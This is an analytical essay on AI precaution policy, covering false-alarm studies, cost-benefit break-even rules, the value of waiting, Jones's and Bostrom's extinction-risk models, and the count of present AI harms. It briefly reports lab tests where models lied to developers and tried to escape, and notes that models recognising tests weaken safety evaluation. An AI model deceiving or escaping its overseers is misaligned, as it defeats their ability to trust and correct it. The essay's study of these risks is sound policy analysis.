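In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. The danger was real in about a third of the cases, such as acid rain, and scientists had not reached a firm conclusion in another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones. In most of the others, regulators had never acted on the alarm, or critics had looked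 at only one of several risks.

The result depends heavily on how doubtful cases were classified. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the study labelled many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Criteria like these would hide false alarms even if there were many.

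Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reached the opposite result in *The Global Warming Alarm*. They collected 26 past alarms about environmental catastrophe and judged that none of the forecasts was accurate. Governments acted in 23 of the cases, and in 20 the action did harm. They concluded that concern about global warming looked like one more false alarm, but the accurate projections by ExxonMobil's scientists count against their method. Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013).

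Neither study shows how often precaution goes wrong. Hansen and Tickner started with 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, so their figure of four in 88 is the share of those claims that held up. Green and Armstrong started with analogies that they and others had proposed. Finding the true rate would require listing every alarm on which governments acted and establishing how each one turned out. Even a reliable rate for chemicals and diseases might not apply to AI.

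### A rule for weighing evidence against cost

How often alarms are false matters less than it seems, because the right standard of evidence depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, e the share of it that early action would avert, D the size of the damage, and C the full cost of acting, including any benefits lost. Doing nothing costs pD on average. Acting costs C plus the harm that still gets through, which is p(1 − e)D. Acting early is therefore cheaper on average when:

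p · e · D > C

Dividing both sides by e · D gives the break-even probability, C / (e · D). Above it, acting is worth the cost.

One of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms illustrates the break-even calculation. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines to protect the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented all of a similar loss, the spending would break even at an epidemic probability between 2% and 3.5%. If it would have prevented half, the range was about 4% to 7%.

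Officials had good reason to think the true probability was higher, because every new strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic. The decision could therefore have been sensible even though the alarm was false. At a break-even probability of 3.5%, a government can respond to a hundred such alarms, find that 96 were false, and still be better off for having responded. But the $135 million cost of the 1976 programme doesn't include the deaths that followed from the vaccination campaign or the attention it took from other health risks.

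For AI, the figures are much less certain. The following table uses invented ones for a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in damage.

| Measure (illustrative) | Cost of acting, C | Share of harm averted, e | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | $50 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| Outside testing before release | $2 billion | 10% | 2% |
| One-year halt to frontier training | $300 billion | 40% | 75% |

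Suppose credible estimates of p range from 1% to 10%. The incident reports are then worthwhile across the whole range, while the halt isn't worthwhile anywhere in it. The decision depends on which estimate is right only for outside testing. A policymaker can therefore make some decisions without settling on a single probability, which addresses much of Narayanan and Kapoor's concern. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, similarly accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but urges analysts not to rely on probabilities alone.

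The rule can also be used to calculate the advantage of measures that are easy to withdraw. Suppose outside testing costs $1 billion a year, and within two years the danger either appears or proves to be imaginary. If legislators then repeal the testing requirement, it will have cost $2 billion, as in the table. If it stays in force for twenty years, it will cost $20 billion, and the break-even probability will rise from 2% to 20%.

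The value of e deserves as much scrutiny as p, although people argue mostly about p. Incident reports avert nothing unless somebody reads them and responds, and no measure averts anything if it arrives too late. If outside testing has a 35% chance of being late, as the 18-month measure did in the earlier example, e falls from 10% to 6.5% and the break-even probability rises to about 3%. Evidence that a measure works can therefore justify it just as well as new evidence of danger can.

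The rule breaks down when D becomes enormous. Someone who counts extinction as the loss of every future human life can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile, however small p is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. How large a sacrifice a small chance of extinction can justify depends partly on how much people value lives, including future ones. Another difficulty is that e would be negative if a restriction drove research to less careful developers and so increased the expected damage. A huge D would magnify that mistake too.

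### What waiting is worth

The rule so far treats the choice as now or never, but a decision-maker can often wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this matters when a choice is permanent. For example, someone who leaves wild land alone can still build on it next year, but building would destroy the wilderness for good. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value, provided that useful information will arrive in the meantime.

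Suppose that a developer can deploy a powerful new system now or a year from now. Deploying it now brings a gain of 10, but if the system is dangerous, society also loses 200 and cannot undo the damage. Waiting a year reveals whether it is dangerous and reduces the gain to 9. These numbers are illustrative. If q is the probability that the system is dangerous, the average results are:

- Deploy now: 10 − 200q
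- Wait, then deploy only if it is safe: 9(1 − q)

Waiting is better than deploying now when 9 − 9q is greater than 10 − 200q, which is true when q is above 1/191, or about 0.5%. Someone who compared deploying now only with never deploying would deploy at any probability below 5%. Between 0.5% and 5%, deploying now is profitable on average, but waiting is better. At 2%, for example, deploying now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8.8.

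Waiting helps only if the developer learns something during the year. If it learns nothing, it faces the same risk as before, with a gain of 9 instead of 10. Waiting is then always worse than deploying at once, and if q is above 5%, the best choice is not to deploy at all. A delay therefore has to include research or testing that can distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one.

Real tests fall in between. Suppose a year of testing never flags a safe system as dangerous but detects only half of the dangerous ones. Waiting is better than deploying immediately only if q exceeds about 1%. If the tests detect only one dangerous system in ten, waiting is never the best choice, because deploying at once is better when q is below 5% and abandoning the system is better when q is above 5%. Such low detection rates are a serious problem where models can recognise the tests.

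Both proponents of early safety measures and their critics can appeal to the argument for delaying irreversible decisions. It supports delaying a release that nobody can reverse, even if the probability of danger is low, and also delaying a law that nobody could repeal.

### Developments governments could not reverse

Governments have reason to protect their ability to restrain AI development, in case they later decide they must. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers what could take that ability away. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, imagines an international agreement that forbids training runs above a set amount of computing power and keeps large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres. He then lists fifteen developments that could make such an agreement unworkable and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

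| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement in training methods | Losing track of existing AI chips | Evasion of chip monitoring |
| New kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer | Losing track of new chip production | Political influence of AI companies |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread across many small sites | States refusing international inspection |
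| Release of such a model | Failure of limits on research | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of AI that can survive and spread on its own | Public dependence on AI and support for it | |
| | Geopolitical change, such as war between the US and China | |

Better training methods are hard to reverse because nobody can unlearn them. They are estimated to cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a model that takes 27,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in three years. Eventually a developer could train it on a cluster too small for inspectors to find.

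A dangerous model is a problem for inspectors even if its developer keeps it private. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and no known method lets one government prove to another that it has deleted them all. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a dangerous successor, so a system that automates AI research could qualify before it had harmed anyone.

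Nobody knows where the points of no return are, and governments may recognise one only after passing it. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, and proposes measures he considers relatively cheap, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor how chips are used. These measures mostly address the middle column. They cannot stop training methods from improving or prevent somebody from building a dangerous model. Doing that would require limits on research or on training itself, which would cost far more. The cheap measures therefore preserve the option for a while, and how long they do so depends largely on how fast training methods improve.

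The table is based on one researcher's judgment, and its importance depends on whether governments would ever want restraint on this scale. Barnett says the measures matter less to a government that would accept weaker guarantees, such as one that relies mainly on making companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

Governments could avoid much of this guesswork if they learned from a limited disaster in time. The smaller disaster would have to come first, governments would have to draw the right lesson from it, and they would have to finish responding before the larger danger arrived. If the chances of these were 60%, 50% and 50%, again as an illustration, the warning would work only 15% of the time, and even then people would have suffered the smaller disaster.

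Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development, doubt all three. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI far more capable than people would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive. A survivable disaster would therefore probably involve a weaker system and point to a different problem. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

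They also expect people to get used to warnings. Models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, usually in contrived situations and only some of the time. They recall that in 2010 some people thought such behaviour would make the world take notice. When it happened, few people reacted, and each slightly worse incident is less newsworthy than the one before.

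Even a large shock may not lead to the obvious precaution. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts worried about laboratories that made viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of it should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, yet by August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted around the world. By contrast, the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had wanted to overthrow it before the attacks and used them as an opportunity.

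A change can also look like a response to a well-known accident even though the change had other causes. US utilities stopped ordering nuclear power stations after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but Hansen and Tickner note that rising costs had already cut orders sharply. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned stations and cancelled nine more.

The record on AI is less bleak than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident hurt nobody, yet it helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress, and several rivals backed him. A minor incident can evidently change minds, although a statement of support falls far short of a working safety measure. The claim that a highly capable AI would give no warning also depends on such systems appearing suddenly, before weaker ones have failed in similar ways.

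The comparison with Iraq suggests that governments tend to respond to a shock with plans that already exist. A draft law or a team of trained inspectors could therefore be useful even if nobody will support using it until something goes wrong. The blueprint that Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed would serve the same purpose, since it sets out in advance which findings should lead to which response.

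### Rules that are hard to undo

Critics of early action reply that bad rules can be permanent too. In Green and Armstrong's cases, government programmes stayed in place after the predicted disasters failed to happen. Their figures are open to doubt, but the possibility that a restriction will outlast its purpose affects the calculation. In the deployment example, waiting was attractive because the developer could still deploy the system once it proved safe. If r is the probability that the restriction stays in force even then and the gain is lost, waiting is worth 9(1 − q)(1 − r).

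If there is a one-in-five chance that the restriction becomes permanent, waiting is better only if the probability of danger is above about 1.5%, compared with 0.5% before. This threshold rises to 2.8% if the chance is even. If the restriction is certain to be permanent, the threshold is 5%, because waiting then means giving up the system for good. Even a permanent restriction can be justified by a modest probability of danger because the possible loss is twenty times the gain. If the loss were only twice the gain, a permanent restriction would be justified only if the probability of danger were above 50%.

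The two kinds of permanence also differ in degree. A legislature can repeal a law, with some political difficulty, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. But repeal does not give back what people lost while the law was in force, such as a medical treatment that arrived too late for some patients. Legislators can lower r by giving a rule an expiry date, after which it lapses unless they renew it. However, opponents can then defeat a rule that is still needed by blocking its renewal.

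## How much cost and delay an uncertain future risk can justify

Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on how much damage it might avert, and if the damage is human extinction, estimating it requires putting a monetary value on lives. Governments already do this for smaller dangers. US agencies generally value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used that figure to estimate what a country should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. His main estimate counts only people now alive.

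Jones started from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but many experts put the risk from AI higher than 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per head. Because the money would protect all their remaining years, people could spread the cost over a decade or two. That would be 5–10% of income a year, if the money could remove the whole risk.

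### Jones's formula

In the model, a society has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a single period, humanity either dies out or survives. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The society chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction people get from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β reduces V slightly because it comes later. At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety costs exactly as much satisfaction as it gains:

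u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of the future. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives:

x/c = [−δ′(x)x / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV / (u′(c)c)]

If s is the share of income spent on safety, then x/c equals s/(1 − s). In words:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

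Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is a multiple of one year's consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. For the risk, Jones took 1% over the next two decades. For effectiveness he took 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. He considers all three figures low. Together they give:

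0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Spending would therefore be just under 1.8% of GDP.

The full model allows for diminishing returns to spending. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%.

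| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Each life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years to act | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, but zero in 33.1%.

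Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. This is roughly the case when ξ × T × W is less than 1, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The society should spend nothing if spending were one-fifth as effective, which gives 0.6, or if the risk were 0.1%, which gives 0.3.

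Even a grave danger may therefore not justify any spending if nobody knows how to reduce it. Jones has no measurements of how effectively spending reduces the danger, and can only try different values. The model also leaves out research into what works, which could be worth paying for even if current methods are useless.

### Current spending on AI safety

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of eleven grant-makers, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, although they include some money twice where one funder gives through another. One per cent of GDP is about 170 times the 2026 total, more than half of which comes from a single organisation,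 Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

These figures leave out governments and AI companies. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors had put about $268 million into safety start-ups. No reliable total includes the companies' own safety teams. But even if governments and companies together spent ten times as much as philanthropists, the sum would be about $20 billion, or 0.06% of GDP.

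The field may not be able to make good use of $310 billion next year. That is more than the $285.9 billion of private investment that went into all AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Trained safety researchers are scarce, so a sudden increase on this scale would probably buy much less safety per dollar. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York argues in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. He also compares AI risk with climate change, a more predictable danger on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

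Lashkari also points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself, so safety spending is hard to separate from delay. With computing power, the delay depends on where a company takes it from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Taking computing power from capability research delays new capabilities, whereas taking it from customers only worsens their service. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. Also cutting capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point. If the model is right, a lab could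 get most of the available safety without any delay, but this result depends on assumed rates at which safety research reduces the danger.

### Extinction risk in exchange for growth

Delaying AI makes people wait for whatever benefits it would bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to get those benefits.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people use it, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss from using AI for another year is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, while the gain is 10%. As people get richer, the value they place on a year of life rises relative to their consumption. They should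 stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon the society reaches that point depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption diminishes. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The ratio then rises from six to ten only when consumption has grown by a factor of about 55 (e⁴), which takes 40 years. At a risk of 1% a year, the society has about a 67% chance of surviving those 40 years, so it accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year's risk is already equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, and the society should not use AI at all.

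Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and it equals 1 for logarithmic utility. When it equals 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. The ratio then reaches ten after only four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and people have run a total risk of about 4%.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes once, when AI is introduced, instead of every year. If humanity survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

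| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because their benefit isn't capped the way the satisfaction from extra wealth is. At a risk aversion of 3, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 2.6%. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* puts measured risk aversion at about 1.5. At that level, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10%, or 34% if AI halves the death rate. Much of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on whether AI would lengthen lives.

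Jones compares taking the gamble now with never taking it, but acknowledges that waiting might be better if safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for a pause, and found that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the first is much worse, and someone who agrees with them should accept less risk than the table suggests.

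### The best timing for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned about human extinction, including from AI. But his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) concludes that people now alive would often benefit from taking large risks to get superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are. He compares the choice to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure fatal diseases and reverse ageing.

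His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live about 1,400 more years. If p is the probability that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

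These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the danger. The best delay depends on the initial risk and the fraction of it that researchers remove each year.

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
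| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

In this model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, so another year is worth waiting only if safety research lowers the risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every year. The first year removes ten percentage points, the second five and the third two and a half, so the best time to launch is during the third year. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the first year's gain is about two points and waiting is barely worthwhile.

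The results depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, centuries of extra life are worth much less to them. With a 50% initial risk and 1% yearly progress, this discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In his more detailed models, the best plan is usually to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. This differs from slowing down now, but it still depends on early preparation, because developers and governments could pause at that stage only if somebody had already created the means to stop and the tests to use during the pause.

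He says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because a badly run pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to less careful developers or to the military. Computer hardware could also keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

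Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays by assuming that 2.5% of people die each year. The rate is this high because the model gives everyone the same risk of death, whatever their age. The actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. With that rate, the recommended delay for the case with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress is several years, compared with eight months in the table.

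The figure of 1,400 years affects the result even more. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful superintelligence would give people lives that long, and that otherwise they would live as long as they do now. The average is then 176 years, and the acceptable risk of killing everyone falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is only 1%, the acceptable risk is still 25%. Someone who distrusts arguments from tiny probabilities of vast harm has equal reason to distrust this result, which depends on a small probability of vast benefit.

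The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today. Bostrom states this limit and says that other considerations matter too, but Häggström replies that an author is responsible for which question he publishes on first. Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider how much people care for others, and argues that this roughly cancels out, since the young care about the old and the old care about the young. This argument leaves out concern for people not yet born.

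Häggström's other objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Unlike a patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Bostrom himself notes that the old and the ill gain most from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait for a safer one. An average over the whole population doesn't determine who has the right to take the risk.

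### What the probabilities are based on

All these models need a probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such numbers are guesses, and this applies to Jones's 1% too. But a probability can be useful even without a record of past cases, because it expresses how strongly someone believes something, and we can check that against their choices. With Jones's other baseline values, a society should spend money on safety if the risk over the next decade is above roughly 0.24%. A government that accepts those values but spends nothing is acting as if the risk were below that level.

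For evidence that the risk is at least that high, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024. Their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10%. Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. Lashkari lists several biases that could distort the answers, including the framing of the questions and how easily people recall vivid scenarios. He quotes Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who said many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also quotes the writer Weiss-Blatt, who objected that people already worried about extinction had funded, worded and analysed the survey. Their involvement is a reason to check the wording, but it doesn't show that the researchers' answers were insincere.

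The survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than it is of the danger's size. The estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament differ enough to change how much spending is justified. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.38% per decade, and the forecasting specialists' much lower figure to about 0.05%. In Jones's baseline model, optimal spending is about 5% of GDP on the experts' estimate and zero on the specialists'. An even spread may be wrong, though, since someone who expects superintelligence soon would put much of the risk in the next decade.

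One response to such disagreement is to prepare for the worst plausible case, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Lashkari suggests this as an alternative to averaging over a single set of probabilities. It would justify more spending if only the size of the risk is in doubt. But safety spending might also achieve nothing in the worst case, and then the same rule would justify saving the money.

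### Very small probabilities of very large losses

Some arguments for preventing extinction apply even at probabilities far below 1%. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom claimed that lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in 100 million, so the claim assumes at least 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million times the number of people alive today. On this reasoning, a government should let 50 million people die if that lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking such a calculation literally.

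The two common ways to avoid this conclusion each have a drawback. A decision-maker can ignore every probability below some cut-off, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and a large risk can be divided into many small ones that all fall below it. Or they can set an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be, but then additional deaths hardly count near that limit.

Jones's approach mostly avoids the problem, since his baseline risk is 1% and he counts only existing people. An individual safety measure may still change the risk by a tiny amount, but then its value is limited too. If the lives of about 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, lowering their risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion, and lowering it by one in a billion is worth $3.4 million. But nobody can measure such a small change or even tell whether it is an improvement. A safety project might make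 extinction slightly more likely, for example by helping a developer release a dangerous model sooner. Anyone who claims a very small reduction needs some evidence that the measure lowers the risk at all before multiplying that reduction by a large number of lives.

### Counting future generations

Benefits to people alive today can justify spending on safety, without giving great weight to people not yet born. Using standard cost-benefit analysis, Shulman and Thornley find that governments should already spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of their present citizens. They argue that appealing to future generations would justify too much, including extreme sacrifices by people alive today that democratic governments can't demand. In Jones's 2025 model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.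 The share of simulations in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33.1% to 15%.

How much delay is justified depends heavily on whether future generations count. Roughly 8% of the people now alive will die over ten years, so a ten-year delay is a serious loss if only they count. But if humanity could flourish for a million years, ten years is one part in 100,000 of that future, and the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to giving extinction this much weight and argues for judging AI by the same standards as other policies.

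David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of the editors of the volume containing Shulman and Thornley's chapter, questions whether the future is likely to be so long. If the risk of extinction is high now and stays high, humanity will probably not survive for many centuries, whatever happens in this one. Suppose the risk is r in every century and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then:

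v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. Removing all of the risk in this century raises it to v/r, or five centuries' worth. The gain is v, one century's worth, whatever the value of r. A pessimist about the risk therefore can't claim that safety work this century has astronomical value unless the danger later falls.

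Many people who worry about AI believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will face much less risk if it survives. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity about 1,000 more centuries on average, so removing the present risk is worth about 200 centuries. Such a low risk would have to last for a very long time, and the main reason to expect it is the hope that a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers. If the risk instead stays at 20% per century, the future amounts to about 400 years on average, and a ten-year delay could mean losing up to 2.5% of it.

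Concern for future people can lower the acceptable risk or raise it, depending on what AI brings. In Jones's earlier paper, with a risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings unlimited wealth but does not lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. The second result assumes that birth rates stay the same, so longer lives also make the population grow faster for ever. It also assumes that humanity has only one chance to get these benefits. If a safer attempt were possible ten years later, future generations would lose almost nothing by waiting.

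## Whether attention to future risks takes from present harms

Governments have limited money and legislative time, so work on preventing a future catastrophe could take both away from helping people AI is harming today. Many researchers who study present harms say this is already happening. To judge whether they are right, we need some idea of how large those harms are, and most of the available figures are poor.

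### Counting present harms

Some of the clearest figures on present harms are for fraud. Victims filed 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025 and reported losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual count of internet crime. Investment scams made up $632 million of this. All investment scams, whether or not the complaint mentioned AI, cost victims more than $8.6 billion, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many people don't realise AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since criminals ran such scams before they had AI. The count also omits victims who never complain, and it includes some who would have lost their money even without AI.

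Financial losses are a poor guide to the harm done to children. Complainants aged 17 or under filed 355 complaints mentioning AI, with losses of only $126,391. Extortion was the crime this age group reported most often, with or without AI. The FBI says sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of the victim, is one cause of the rise in online crime against minors.

Report counts can greatly exaggerate trends in AI-generated sexual images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data intended for training its models. It was searching for known images of real victims, and none of the 380,000 reports it sent in the first half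 of the year concerned AI-generated material, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Amazon staff later reviewed its 1,098,047 detections, judged 99.6% to be false alarms and confirmed 4,376. Of the remaining reports to NCMEC, more than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate them. For sexual images made without consent more generally, Bengio and colleagues found ample evidence that the harm occurs but little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

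Biased decisions are even harder to count. A fraud victim eventually notices the missing money, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns whether software made the decision or how it treated other people. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing many cases. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), a study of software that US health providers used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs, and because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. A complaints system would not have revealed the problem, because the patients could not see it.

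Harm to vulnerable chatbot users is known mostly from individual cases. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite news coverage of the suicides of a man in Belgium, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in Florida and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California. They note that people tend to overestimate how common an event is when they can easily recall an example. Even a complete list of such deaths would not show how many of these people would have died without the chatbot, or how many others a chatbot had helped.

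Present harms therefore have real victims but often no reliable total. This weakens any attempt to rank them against future risks by size.

### The distraction argument and the opposite complaint

Timnit Gebru, known for her research on the harms of AI, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

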